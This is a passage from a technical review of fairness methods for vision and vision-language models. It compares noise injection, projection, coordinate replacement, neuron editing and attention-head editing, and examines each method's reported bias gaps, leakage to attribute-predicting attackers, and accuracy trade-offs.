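Noise alone made the attribute much harder to recover but barely changed the gap. Adversarial training narrowed the gap, but a newly trained attacker recovered the attribute at least as easily as before. Leakage and unequal treatment can therefore change independently. When the groups are the same size, an attacker accuracy of 66.3% is compatible with a demographic parity gap of 33 points, so a classifier trained on skewed data can still use plenty of information about the attribute.

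The combination had the smallest gaps in both tests. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that noise stabilizes adversarial training, which is hard to tune. If so, noise can help another method reduce bias even though it does little on its own.

### Aiming the noise at one attribute

The text experiments added noise to the whole embedding, whereas *FairNVT* adds it only to a separate sensitive embedding. In its main tests, which use only images, the pretrained vision transformer's weights stay frozen. The researchers add small networks, called adapters, to the transformer's layers. The adapters and classifiers together have 5.4 million trainable weights, about 6% as many as the transformer.

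The method handles each photograph in four steps:

1. The transformer processes the photograph with one set of adapters to produce a task embedding, and with another set to produce a sensitive embedding. Each has 768 numbers. For the smiling task, the first should carry information about the expression and the second about gender.
2. The method clips the sensitive embedding e to a maximum length C: e_clipped = e / max(1, ‖e‖ / C).
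3. The method adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation Cσ to every coordinate of the clipped embedding.
4. It joins the task embedding and the noisy sensitive embedding end to end, and a classifier predicts the label from the resulting 1,536 numbers.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of four losses:

L = L_task + β₁ · L_sensitive + β₂ · L_orth + β₃ · L_fair

The first two penalize wrong predictions of the task label and the protected attribute. A separate classifier predicts the attribute from the clean sensitive embedding, which encourages the sensitive adapters to collect that information. The orthogonality loss, L_orth, penalizes similarity between the two embeddings and statistical dependence between the task embedding and the attribute. The fairness loss targets the demographic parity gap directly:

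L_fair = |average p for group 0 − average p for group 1|

where p is the predicted probability of the positive label. Errors on the main task do not update the sensitive adapters, so these cannot learn to send task information through the noise. The system adds fresh noise both in training and at inference, but it needs attribute labels only in training.

### Smaller gaps in face classification

The researchers tested *FairNVT* on CelebA and on UTKFace, a set of about 20,000 face photographs labeled by age and gender. The table compares it with the same transformer and an ordinary task adapter. Each figure is an average over three runs. The equalized odds gap is the average of the true positive and false positive gaps.

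| Task and protected attribute | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) | True positive gap (points) | Equalized odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, gender (CelebA) | 89.6% → 93.1% | 16.4 → 9.1 | 6.9 → 0.7 | 5.2 → 2.5 |
| Big nose, age (CelebA) | 81.2% → 83.4% | 30.8 → 22.9 | 26.4 → 17.3 | 22.0 → 11.1 |
| Wavy hair, gender (CelebA) | 84.4% → 87.8% | 37.8 → 30.4 | 37.0 → 23.6 | 27.6 → 17.1 |
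| Gender, age (UTKFace) | 97.3% → 97.7% | 19.5 → 18.2 | 1.3 → 0.6 | 3.1 → 0.9 |

Every gap narrowed while accuracy rose, which suggests that the gaps did not narrow through lower accuracy for every group. But the paper does not report accuracy for each group, so accuracy may still have fallen for one of them. The debiasing probably did not cause the gain in accuracy on smiling, because a version without noise, fairness loss or orthogonality loss also reached 93.1%.

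On the smiling task, part of the parity gap comes from the labels, which mark women and men as smiling at different rates. FairViT, a masking method that the researchers used for comparison, had a parity gap of 15.7 points but an equalized odds gap of only 1.9, so most of its parity gap must come from the labels. Lowering the gap to 9.1 points therefore requires some errors that favour one group.

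Results on other pairs of attributes varied. The parity gap between men and women dropped from 33.1 to 8.1 points for "big nose" but rose from 10.8 to 11.2 for "wearing glasses". Some competing methods did better on individual tasks. On "big nose" and age, for example, a method that trains extra input vectors reached a parity gap of 16.1 points with nearly the same overall accuracy.

### How much of the improvement comes from noise

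The researchers added the components one at a time to separate their effects. For each version, they report the settings with the highest accuracy.

| Version | Parity gap, smiling/gender | True positive gap, smiling/gender | Parity gap, big nose/age | True positive gap, big nose/age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 16.4 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 26.4 |
| Fairness loss alone | 11.1 | 1.1 | 22.2 | 11.6 |
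| Fairness loss and sensitive embedding | 14.4 | 5.8 | 27.3 | 12.2 |
| Everything except noise | 12.3 | 4.4 | 27.2 | 13.5 |
| Everything | 9.1 | 0.7 | 22.9 | 17.3 |

For smiling, adding noise as the last component lowers the parity gap from 12.3 to 9.1 points. Much of that improvement reverses an increase caused by the design itself. The fairness loss alone had lowered the gap to 11.1, and giving the classifier a clean sensitive embedding raised it again. A fairer test of the noise would train both sets of adapters and then give the classifier only the task embedding, but the ablations do not include that version.

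For big nose and age, noise narrows the parity gap but widens the true positive gap from 13.5 to 17.3 points. The equalized odds gap still falls from 13.5 to 11.1, which implies that the false positive gap shrank from 13.5 to 4.9. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, drops from 74.7% to 71.5%, while overall accuracy barely changes. This suggests that the noisy version misses more people labeled as having big noses. The fairness loss alone gives smaller gaps on all three measures, though its accuracy is 2.7 points lower.

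The full method's results on this task also vary too much to credit noise with an improvement of about 4 points. Its parity gap is 22.9 points in the main table, 15.8 in a separate test of inference randomness, and 12.3 with half the training batch size.

A second ablation on smiling and gender contradicts the first. It uses one random seed and reports an attacker's accuracy for every version. With the orthogonality loss switched on throughout, the results are:

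| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Without fairness loss | Parity gap 14.3, attacker 99.0% | Parity gap 14.5, attacker 52.9% |
| With fairness loss | Parity gap 9.3, attacker 99.0% | Parity gap 9.1, attacker 52.1% |

Here the fairness loss accounts for nearly all of the reduction in the gap, and noise accounts for the drop in the attacker's accuracy. The version with everything except noise has a gap of 9.3 points, compared with 12.3 in the first ablation. Choosing the most accurate run for each version may explain the difference, since those runs can have different settings. The results also come from a single seed, which is weak evidence, but Maheshwari and colleagues found the same separation between leakage and gaps in text and attribute labels.

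Varying the strength of each component supports the same conclusion. When the researchers raised σ from 1 to 100, the parity gap stayed between 9.1 and 9.4 points, while the attacker's accuracy fell from 67.4% to 50.5%. When they raised the weight of the fairness loss from 0 to 1, the parity gap fell from 14.5 to 5.7 points. However, the equalized odds gap was 6.1 points at the highest weight, compared with 2.5 at the weight they chose, so bringing the positive rates closer together eventually made the error rates less equal.

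Splitting the embedding reduces the accuracy lost to noise, as the theory of targeted noise predicts. When the researchers added noise to the transformer's original embedding instead, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 86.4%, and the attacker still recovered gender 89.5% of the time.

### Testing whether gender is gone

The main smiling experiment clipped the sensitive embedding to a maximum length of C = 10 and used σ = 5, which gives the noise a standard deviation of 5C in every direction. The noise vector is typically about 139 times as long as the longest permitted embedding. Two clipped embeddings can be at most 2C apart, so if the groups are equally large, no attacker can identify the group from one noisy copy with more than Φ(0.2) = 57.9% accuracy. Averaging T noisy copies raises this limit to Φ(0.2 · √T).

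| What the attacker sees | Accuracy on gender in *FairNVT* | Limit for the sensitive embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Clean sensitive embedding | 99.0% | None |
| One noisy sensitive embedding | 51.7% | 57.9% |
| Task embedding | 68.3% | Not applicable |
| Joined embedding, one noise draw | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Joined embedding, 5 draws averaged | 63.6% | 67.3% |
| Joined embedding, 50 draws averaged | 92.5% | 92.1% |

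With 50 draws, the attacker performs close to the limit given by the formula, and can slightly exceed it because the joined embedding also includes the task embedding. The noise therefore protects the sensitive embedding when it is released once, but almost none of that protection remains after 50 releases. The researchers point out that fixing the random seed makes predictions reproducible, but anyone who knows the seed can subtract the noise.

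The 52.1% accuracy for the joined embedding must understate the gender information in it. The joined embedding contains the entire task embedding, from which an attacker can predict gender with 68.3% accuracy, so an attacker that ignored the noisy half would do at least that well. The paper's text gives a figure of about 80% for the task embedding, which disagrees with its table. The larger gender group also makes up about 57% of CelebA, so guessing that group every time would beat 52.1%.

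The large random numbers in the noisy half probably disrupt the attacker's training. In another run, the researchers reduced C from 10 to 1, which made the noise ten times smaller in absolute terms, and the attacker's accuracy on the joined embedding rose to 89.0%. The limit for the sensitive half depends only on σ and was still 57.9%, so that half can have added at most about 8 points. An attacker using only the task half in that run must therefore have been able to predict gender with an accuracy of roughly 80% or more.

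The researchers also tried attackers with 3 and 10 hidden layers, which reached 52.2% and 52.4%. The input to these larger networks contained the same large amount of noise. Rescaling the noisy half, or deleting it before training the attacker, would have been a more demanding test.

*FairNVT* acknowledges that some gender information remains in the task embedding and uses the fairness loss to address it. It also warns that the task embedding may not be reliably reusable as a debiased embedding for other tasks. The fairness loss only discourages one classifier from using the remaining information, so a new classifier trained on the same embedding for another task could still use it.

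An additional experiment used text-only BERT to predict people's occupations from short biographies, as a limited check on whether gender affects the output. Accuracy was 72.8% with ordinary training and 80.6% with *FairNVT*, and the parity gap fell from 2.0 to 1.6 points. The researchers also swapped the gendered words in biographies. Changing "she" to "he" in one nurse's biography lowered the ordinary model's probability for the correct occupation from 0.917 to 0.624, while the probability with *FairNVT* rose from 0.890 to 0.926. Among the nine pairs for which the paper gives both scores, swapping the words changed the probability less with *FairNVT* in seven and more in two, including a dentist's biography. The experiment tested the whole method, so it does not show what the noise contributed.

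The researchers list VLMs as future work. A CLIP-type model would need a different design because it has no classifier to take the extra noisy half as input. In a generative VLM, the method would have to handle many patch vectors.

### Noise that puts gender back

*FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) uses noise for a different purpose. Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text prompts, tends to draw one gender for a given profession. The paper's method changes the prompt's embedding before Stable Diffusion uses it and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

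The method first learns which directions carry group information, using prompts with known groups such as "a lady playing computer". It looks for a matrix P whose columns are the directions to keep:

minimize −Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖², subject to PᵀP = I

Σ describes how the prompt embeddings vary, and B contains one vector for each group, computed from that group's embeddings. The first term rewards P for keeping as much of the variation as possible. The second penalizes it for keeping group-specific directions, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. The method then projects each prompt embedding E onto the directions it has kept:

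E′ = PPᵀE

Like LEACE, this method targets only linear differences between groups. It can also make faces look oddly neutral. In one example, it removed a firefighter's beard.

The noise restores the missing variety. For each group g, the researchers subtract the average of all prompt embeddings from the group's average to get a direction ν_g. They measure how far the group's real prompts extend along this direction, draw one of those values at random as δ, and compute

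E″ = E′ + ε · δ · ν_g

Here ε is the strength of the noise, not a privacy parameter. The method adds this noise only to the embedding that summarizes the whole prompt. The token embeddings go through the projection but receive no noise.

As a simplified example, suppose prompts about men lie near +2 on the gender direction, prompts about women lie near −2, and "a CEO" lies at +1.5. The projection moves "a CEO" to 0. The noise might then move it to +1.8 for one picture and −2.1 for the next, so the generator draws a recognizable man and then a recognizable woman.

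### Results for 100 professions

Fu and colleagues tested the method on 100 professions, with 12 pictures for each. A classifier called DeepFace labelled the faces, and the researchers scored the mix of groups with

Fairness = 1 − Σ|p_i − 1/k| / (2(1 − 1/k))

where k is the number of groups and p_i is the share of group i. With two groups, the score is simply twice the share of the less common one. Unmodified Stable Diffusion scored 0.167 for gender, which corresponds to an average of 8% for the less common gender. The method raised the score to 0.56, or 28%.

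A generator whose output was decided by a fair coin flip for each picture would average only about 0.77, because batches of 12 rarely split exactly six to six. A perfect score of 1 is therefore not a realistic target for a random method, and this method closes most of the gap between the original score and 0.77.

It improved less on other attributes. The score rose from 0.193 to 0.389 for race and from 0.165 to 0.412 for three age groups. When the researchers treated gender and race together, the scores were 0.537 and 0.32.

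Writing the desired gender into each prompt, in equal numbers, is much simpler and did better on gender, scoring 0.732 and slightly improving image quality. Fu and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because someone has to tailor the prompts by hand. Among the automatic methods, the closest competitor scored 0.547. The difference of 0.013 between the two methods is smaller than the standard deviation of the main method's scores across random seeds, which was about 0.024.

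The changes also reduced fidelity somewhat. For gender, the match between picture and prompt fell from 0.785 to 0.771, and a separate measure of image quality fell from 0.574 to 0.541. Pictures of CEOs became less consistent in background and style when the method treated gender and race together. CLIP calculates the match score, so part of the drop in that score may come from CLIP's weaker association between some professions and women. DeepFace introduces another uncertainty because it assigns even an androgynous face to one gender, so a set of such faces could look balanced if its labels happened to split evenly.

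### Which kind of noise helps

Fu and colleagues compared several kinds of noise for gender:

| Change to the prompt embedding | Fairness | Match to prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection and noise from real group values | 0.455 | 0.808 | 0.567 |
| Projection and the average of those values | 0.432 | 0.788 | 0.472 |
| Projection and +1 or −1 along the gender direction | 0.258 | 0.760 | 0.542 |
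| Projection and a constant shift | 0.242 | 0.757 | 0.541 |
| Projection and Gaussian noise in all directions | 0.167 | 0.758 | 0.560 |
| No projection | 0.136 | 0.817 | 0.631 |

Plain Gaussian noise has little effect because only a tiny part of it lies along the gender direction. The rest changes other features of the picture without changing the mix of men and women. Skipping the projection gives the lowest fairness score, which suggests that noise alone cannot overcome the influence of the original prompt. Real group values may work better than +1 or −1 because they produce more realistic variation, as the researchers argue, or because they produce larger steps. The comparison doesn't report the strength of each kind of noise, so either explanation is possible.

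The standard method scores 0.56 in the main test and 0.455 in this comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The comparison may have used far fewer prompts. With 12 pictures per prompt and two genders, each prompt's score is a multiple of 1/6. Seven of the eight fairness scores in the full comparison match multiples of 1/66 to three decimal places, as they would if each were an average over 11 prompts. If so, the large difference between 0.455 and 0.167 is still informative, but smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

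The researchers report results without noise only as the starting point of a curve over noise strength. As the strength rises from 0 to 1, fairness improves, most clearly when the method addresses gender and race together, while image quality and the match to the prompt decline moderately. The projection weakens the link between a profession and one gender, and the noise then pushes individual pictures towards different genders.

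### Randomizing an attribute and erasing it

Noise makes it harder to infer a real person's gender or race from an embedding in the text and image classifiers, while in the image generator it makes gender vary from picture to picture. It doesn't hide gender in any one picture, and an attacker could often tell from a single noisy embedding whether the generator would produce an image of a man or a woman.

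This is a reasonable goal for a generator, because the person in the picture does not exist and the prompt leaves the gender open. The dependence of gender on profession should disappear. If the generator produced half men and half women for every profession, gender and profession would be independent even though the gender of each face was obvious. This generator would fail a leakage test on the individual embeddings, although its output would no longer follow the stereotype.

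Randomizing gender causes errors when a model captions a photograph of a real person. A model that chose "man" or "woman" at random would have no demographic parity gap in its wording, but half of its gendered captions would be wrong. Neutral wording or closer attention to the person would avoid those errors.

Randomizing also leaves the original association in place. When Fu and colleagues varied the strength of the noise for firefighters, negative values produced mostly men and large positive values mostly women. Men and women were balanced at a value slightly above zero, so some of the bias toward men remained after the projection. They attribute this to the predominance of men in the prompts used to learn the projection. The noise here acts as an adjustable shift along a gender direction, much like the steering methods that use learned directions without randomness.

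Prompts such as "the Pope" and "a middle ages blacksmith" still produced mostly men. Fu and colleagues count this as a strength, because the method preserves the gender that a prompt implies. It is also evidence that the method does not erase gender, since the embedding still contains enough information for the generator to draw a man. The case for keeping the blacksmiths mostly male is weaker than for the Pope, because it depends on how common women were in the trade, and the method tries to weaken the same kind of association for modern professions.

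d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, control the proportions directly by assigning each picture in a batch to a group according to a quota and guiding it towards that group as the generator works. They note that the same mechanism could also set a group's share to zero.

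## Experiments that steer, delete or replace parts of an embedding

In the image generator, the noise that worked best was a random step along a gender direction. Other methods look for the part of an embedding that carries the attribute, then delete it, overwrite it or shift it by a chosen amount. An attacker can average out random noise but not these deliberate changes. However, the method has to find the right part of the embedding.

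### Deleting coordinates and directions

In *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2021) introduced CLIP-clip, an early method that deletes parts of an embedding. They used caption words to label photographs as male, female or neutral and estimated how much information each coordinate of CLIP's image embedding contains about that label. They then deleted the 100 most informative coordinates, about a fifth of the total, from both the image and text embeddings. The method does not require retraining CLIP.

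Later comparisons found that search results became less skewed but also less accurate. On Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, Jung and colleagues found that skew in the top 100 results fell from 0.172 to 0.092, while the share of searches that ranked the correct photograph first fell from 58.9% to 57.7%. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger CLIP on another collection, COCO. Skew across combinations of gender and skin tone fell from 0.134 to 0.099, but the share of searches that placed the correct photograph in the top five also fell, from 83.8% to 76.1%.

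Deleting coordinates works poorly if gender information is spread thinly over many of them. If 512 independent coordinates contribute equally to a signal that lets an attacker infer gender with 97.7% accuracy, deleting 100 of them lowers the accuracy only to 96.4%. CLIP-clip also scores each coordinate separately, so it can miss two coordinates that reveal gender only in combination. The original bias measure averages signed differences between the shares of men and women, so a search that returns only men and another that returns only women cancel out.

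Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, remove directions instead of coordinates. They embed prompts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", put the results in the columns of a matrix A, and multiply each text embedding u by

P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

This deletes the component of u along the prompt directions. The image embedding v stays the same, but its component along those directions no longer affects the dot product, because (P₀u) · v = (P₀u) · (P₀v). Gender can therefore stop influencing the match score through these directions, even though an attacker with access to the image embeddings can recover it as easily as before.

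The weak point is the estimate of the direction. If the prompts point 20° away from the direction that really separates photographs of men and women, the projection leaves sin 20° = 34% of the gender component in place. Chuang and colleagues therefore add a calibration step that uses pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", which should have the same embedding once gender is gone:

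minimize ‖P − P₀‖² + (λ / |S|) · Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

S is the set of pairs, zᵢ and zⱼ are the two embeddings in a pair, and λ sets the strength of the calibration. The solution shrinks embeddings along the directions in which the pairs differ most.

They tested the method on classifying hair colour in CelebA, where blond hair correlates with gender. With the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, the lowest accuracy for any combination of hair colour and gender was 72.8% originally, 71.1% after plain projection and 76.1% after calibration. Calibration reduced average accuracy from 87.6% to 86.2%. In searches of FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled by gender, race and age, calibration halved the gender MaxSkew@1000 of a smaller CLIP from 0.206 to 0.102. For ViT-L/14, gender MaxSkew@1000 fell only from 0.206 to 0.200, but race MaxSkew@1000 fell from 0.768 to 0.461.

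Lian and colleagues point out that projection can also delete content. The embeddings of "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" both contain "doctor", so removing both directions also removes some of the information about the occupation. Their method instead removes most of the difference between the two embeddings and keeps a calculated remainder to limit the damage. On Flickr30K, it lowered MaxSkew@1000 from 0.203 to 0.118, while the share of searches with the correct photograph in the top five fell only slightly, from 91.0% to 90.4%.

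They also tested plain projection on Stable Diffusion. For five difficult prompts that specified a gender, the share of pictures showing that gender fell from 75.4% to 53.4%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Chuang and colleagues had used only the calibration, without the projection, in their own image generation experiments because they wanted to balance gender without erasing it. The average share of the more common gender in those experiments fell from about 79% to 75% for professions they had not used to fit the method.

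### Overwriting coordinates with ambiguous values

Jung and colleagues call their replacement method SFID, for Selective Feature Imputation for Debiasing. It has four steps:

1. Train a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to predict gender from the embeddings of FairFace photographs. For text embeddings, use short biographies instead.
2. Rank the coordinates by their importance to the forest's predictions and select the top 50.
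3. Find validation examples that the forest classifies with low confidence, and average their values in those 50 coordinates.
4. Write these averages into the same coordinates of every new embedding.

Unlike CLIP-clip, the forest can use combinations of coordinates. The overwritten coordinates carry no information about gender because they are the same for everyone. Setting all fifty to zero would also remove that information, so any advantage of replacement has to come from how the rest of the model handles the new values. If a coordinate is usually near 5 for men and near 3 for women, an ambiguous face might have a value of 4. Zero would be far outside the normal range, and a language model that receives the embedding might process it as a signal for something unrelated.

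In image search, there is less reason to expect a difference. For a given query, a constant adds the same amount to every image's dot product, so it can change the ranking only through the lengths of the embeddings. Jung and colleagues compared the options on XVLM, another model that matches images with text:

| Values in the 50 coordinates | Classification accuracy | Gap between genders (points) | Correct photograph ranked first | Skew@100 |
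|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.7% | 10.7 | 81.4% | 0.446 |
| Zeros | 54.7% | 8.8 | 71.6% | 0.223 |
| Gaussian noise | 42.9% | 8.6 | 68.3% | 0.446 |
| Ambiguous averages | 53.7% | 8.1 | 73.8% | 0.041 |

Noise hurt performance the most. Replacing parts of the embedding with averages gave better search results than setting them to zero, but slightly lower classification accuracy. The skew values are suspicious because the original model and the noisy one have the same skew to four decimal places, although their search accuracy differs by 13 points. Such a match would be very unlikely in an average over many queries, so the skew values were probably averaged over very few.

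The results of the main experiments look better. With CLIP ViT-B/32, SFID lowered the skew on Flickr30K from 0.172 to 0.074, while the share of correct first results fell only from 58.9% to 58.5%. On FACET, a collection of full-body photographs classified into 52 kinds of people, the average gap fell from 11.6 to 10.2 points with no loss of accuracy. Captions improved less clearly. For CLIP-Cap, a score that combines gender errors with the difference in errors between men and women fell from 3.24 to 3.12, a change far smaller than its margin of error, and a measure of caption quality fell from 34.6 to 32.1.

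Lian and colleagues found weaker results with ViT-L/14. SFID narrowed the largest gap on CelebA from 45.0 to 41.6 points, but on FACET the average gap in true positive rates widened from 8.9 to 9.3. On Flickr30K, MaxSkew@1000 fell from 0.203 to 0.136, but the share of searches that returned the correct photograph in the top five also fell, from 91.0% to 86.8%. They attribute the poor transfer to training on faces, since the photographs in FACET and Flickr30K show whole bodies and varied scenes.

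### Switching off "social neurons"

A single coordinate often mixes several concepts, so deleting it can remove more than gender. An and colleagues designed DebiasLens to separate the concepts first. They train a sparse autoencoder on face photographs or captions, without demographic labels. This small network expands an embedding into eight times as many units, keeps most of them at zero for any one input, and then reconstructs the original embedding.

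They do need labels to find the "social neurons". They look for units that are active for at least 90% of one group but do not reach that threshold for any other, and choose the one with the highest average activation in each group. At inference, they set these units to zero, reconstruct the embedding as v̂, and blend it with the original v:

v′ = αv̂ + (1 − α)v

The standard setting is α = 0.6. On CLIP ViT-B/16, editing the text encoder lowered the gender MaxSkew@1000 from 0.219 to 0.071 for adjectives and from 0.335 to 0.162 for occupations. Accuracy on Imagenette, an easy test with ten kinds of objects, fell from 99.1% to 98.5%. Editing the image encoder lowered the adjective skew to 0.142, and editing both encoders lowered it to 0.111, a smaller reduction than from editing the text encoder alone.

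A control experiment on the image encoder casts doubt on the role of the gender neurons. The researchers switched off different units and measured MaxSkew for each attribute:

| Units switched off (α = 0.6) | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.141 | 0.958 | 0.610 |
| Gender | 0.139 | 0.956 | 0.609 |
| Age | 0.138 | 0.832 | 0.591 |
| Race | 0.140 | 0.949 | 0.558 |

Age and race neurons had a clear effect on their own attributes. Gender neurons did almost no better than random ones, although the unedited model's gender value was 0.188 or 0.219, depending on the table. Nearly all of the improvement for gender must therefore come from passing the embedding through the autoencoder, which reconstructs it imperfectly. The imperfect reconstruction also explains why Imagenette accuracy dropped from 99.5% to 59.1% when using only the autoencoder's output (α = 1). In the text encoder,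 however, the gender neurons did affect gender bias specifically.

The blend limits how much information the method can remove. Suppose gender sits in one coordinate and the autoencoder turns that coordinate into a constant. The blend still contains 40% of the original signal. The difference between the groups and the spread within them shrink by the same factor, so an attacker's accuracy at predicting gender stays at 97.7%. The coordinate has less influence on the match score but still carries the same information. Chuang and colleagues' calibration has the same effect when used without the projection.

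An and colleagues also edited the image encoders of generative VLMs. They asked LLaVA-1.5 yes-or-no questions about people's skills, traits and jobs, and measured the share of questions with significantly different answers for men and women. At α = 0.6, this share fell from 62% to 50%, and the score on a benchmark of general ability was 1,454, compared with 1,440 originally. At α = 1, the share fell to 41%, but the benchmark score dropped to 1,152. InternVL2's accuracy in identifying questions that could not be answered from the picture rose from 83.8% to 86.7% for gender and from 43.1% to 47.5% for age.

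### Editing attention heads

Each attention layer in CLIP's image encoder has several heads, which select and pass on information in parallel. The final embedding is approximately the sum of contributions from these heads and other components, so researchers can replace one head's contribution without changing the others. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) use this in a method called Locate-Then-Correct.

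The researchers take images that go against a stereotype and compare those that CLIP misclassifies with those it gets right. They treat attention heads with more influence in the errors as sources of the spurious cue and replace each head's output with its average over the dataset. For heads with more influence in the correct answers, they strengthen the output along directions that describe the task, derived from text written by GPT-4o.

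The main test used GenderBias-VL, a set of artificially generated pictures of workers that includes a male and a female version for each occupation. The gaps below are differences in classification accuracy between the two versions.

| OpenCLIP model | Gap, ten most biased occupations (points) | Gap, all test occupations (points) | MaxSkew@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.0 → 10.0 | 16.3 → 9.4 | 0.299 → 0.219 |
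| ViT-L/14 | 54.7 → 18.0 | 12.9 → 9.8 | 0.271 → 0.214 |
| ViT-H/14 | 67.7 → 27.4 | 15.2 → 10.1 | 0.283 → 0.226 |

The figures for all occupations are more reliable than those for the ten worst. The researchers picked the ten worst using the original model's results, so some of those gaps were large by chance and would shrink after almost any change. One competing method narrowed the gap for the worst ten to 65.2 points even though it widened the overall gap of ViT-B/16 to 18.3. The main gender results do not include overall accuracy, so they cannot rule out that gaps narrowed because accuracy fell for the gender the model had served better. On a dataset of birds, average accuracy rose.

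Replacing the heads' output without boosting other heads reduced MaxSkew@1000 on FairFace from 0.313 to 0.168 for ViT-B/16, but only from 0.301 to 0.262 for ViT-L/14. Yeo and colleagues found no difference between using averages and zeros as replacements in this experiment. One likely reason is that each head's output is added to a sum, so using an average instead of zero shifts every image embedding by the same amount.

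In the bird experiments, one head linked the background to the type of bird and another recognized the background itself. In the gender experiments, the same heads both recognized gender and linked it to occupation, so an edit could not cut that link without also removing some of the model's ability to recognize gender.

*Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* (2026) edits attention heads only at the token that summarizes the whole image, either setting their output to zero or replacing it with a typical value for a demographic group. It reports less gender and ethnicity bias with no loss of performance, though its abstract gives no figures. The performance claim is worth checking carefully because Madasu, Lal and Howard found in *Pruning the Paradox* that the most informative heads in CLIP both improve performance and amplify bias.

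### Combining answers for several groups

Removing gender from the visual representation may not be enough to debias a generative VLM. In *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) projected a gender direction out of LLaVA-1.5's visual representation, and the model's bias score on GenderBias-VL fell only from 23.2 to 22.4. They suggest that bias inside a model does not always match bias in its answers. Their own method keeps the gender information and adds a version of the image for each of the other groups.

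The researchers first train a linear classifier at each layer of the image encoder, using 1,000 photographs per group. Its weights give a direction d between two groups. To create a counterfactual, they shift the visual representation h away from the person's apparent group:

h′ = h − α · P(h) · σ · d

P(h) is the classifier's output at the last visual layer, σ is the typical spread of values at the layer being edited, and α sets the strength of the edit. For race, the method creates a separate version for each of the other three groups in the data.

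The language model then processes the original and shifted versions side by side. At each step, the method converts the outputs of the middle and late layers into next-word probabilities and picks the layer where the two versions differ most. It combines their scores at that layer and uses the result to generate the next word. To exclude implausible words, it allows only those with at least a tenth of the top word's probability in the original version.

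This combination gives more weight to words with a low value of −p ln p, where p is the word's probability. That value never exceeds 0.37, so with two versions and the standard setting each weight lies between 0.41 and 0.59, and the method is close to a plain average.

Averaging can close a gap without weakening the stereotype. Suppose the model gives "CEO" a probability of 80% for a photograph of a man and 30% for one of an otherwise identical woman. If the shift is perfect, both photographs produce the same two probabilities, which average 55%. The model still contains the original association, which returns in full when someone turns the method off.

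The method reduced bias by an average of 61.21% across three models on the ten most biased pairs of occupations in GenderBias-VL. MMBench and MMMU test general ability to answer questions about images.

| Model | Bias score | Accuracy on the same questions | MMBench | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.2 → 7.9 | 68.5% → 68.9% | 62.9% → 62.5% | 33.3% → 36.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.7 → 4.1 | 77.7% → 76.0% | 83.9% → 81.7% | 38.7% → 40.0% |
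| InternVL2 | 16.2 → 9.1 | 76.1% → 78.8% | 82.6% → 82.4% | 50.0% → 49.3% |

These are large reductions for a small loss of ability, though the researchers tuned α on a tenth of each bias benchmark and tested on the rest. Individual answers can still get worse. For a picture of a female legal secretary, one of the models originally gave the correct occupation a probability of 93.7%, compared with 77.3% for the male version. Afterwards, the probabilities were 75.5% for the woman and 82.2% for the man. The gap narrowed from 16.4 to 6.6 points and reversed, mostly because the probability for the woman fell.

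The method reduced racial bias by an average of 47.97% on ModSCAN, which asks a model to match faces with occupations, descriptions and personality traits. LLaVA-1.5 originally matched "terrorist" with Black people's faces 39.2% of the time and with White people's faces 12.2% of the time, and the method changed these shares to 28.7% and 25.4%. Equal shares count as ideal on this benchmark, although a better answer would be that nobody can tell this from a face.

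The method also reduced differences in stereotyped wording between descriptions of men and women by 38.22%. In the paper's example, the new description of a female CEO no longer includes the word "attractive". However, it also mentions a pink and white outfit where the original had a brown jacket and white shirt, so at least one of the two descriptions must be wrong about her clothes. Measures of stereotyped words and positive tone would not detect such an error.

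### Keeping gender when it is visible

All of these methods can neutralize gender where it is relevant. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026) object in *BioPro* to treating every image alike. If a skateboarder has their back to the camera, a caption should say "person", but if a photograph clearly shows a woman, the caption may say "woman". They call this difference-aware fairness. The term comes from research on text-only models and means that fair treatment sometimes requires recognizing differences between groups.

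BioPro starts with 5,000 pairs of synthetic images that differ mainly in the person's gender. It feeds them to a generative VLM, subtracts the female representation from the male one in each pair, and finds the k directions that account for most of the differences. With these directions as the columns of U, it removes gender from a representation h by projection:

h′ = (I − UUᵀ)h

BioPro applies this projection only if gender appears weak in the image. It measures the absolute size of h along the first gender direction, which tends to be larger when a person's gender is clear. Using photographs that annotators labelled as clear or unsure, the researchers fit one curve to the values for ambiguous images, pₙ, and another to those for clear images, pₑ. They then choose the threshold δ that maximizes

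(share of pₙ below δ) + λ · (share of pₑ above δ)

The best threshold is the value of δ at which pₙ(δ) = λ · pₑ(δ). The method projects images below this threshold and leaves those above it unchanged.

The researchers tested captions for COCO photographs and counted how many contained a gendered word:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5, ambiguous | LLaVA-1.5, clear | LLaVA-NeXT, ambiguous | LLaVA-NeXT, clear |
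|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.2% | 80.3% | 15.9% | 72.6% |
| SFID | 35.5% | 79.7% | 16.3% | 73.4% |
| Projection for every image | 20.3% | 61.9% | 11.3% | 55.5% |
| BioPro | 23.0% | 68.7% | 12.3% | 64.1% |

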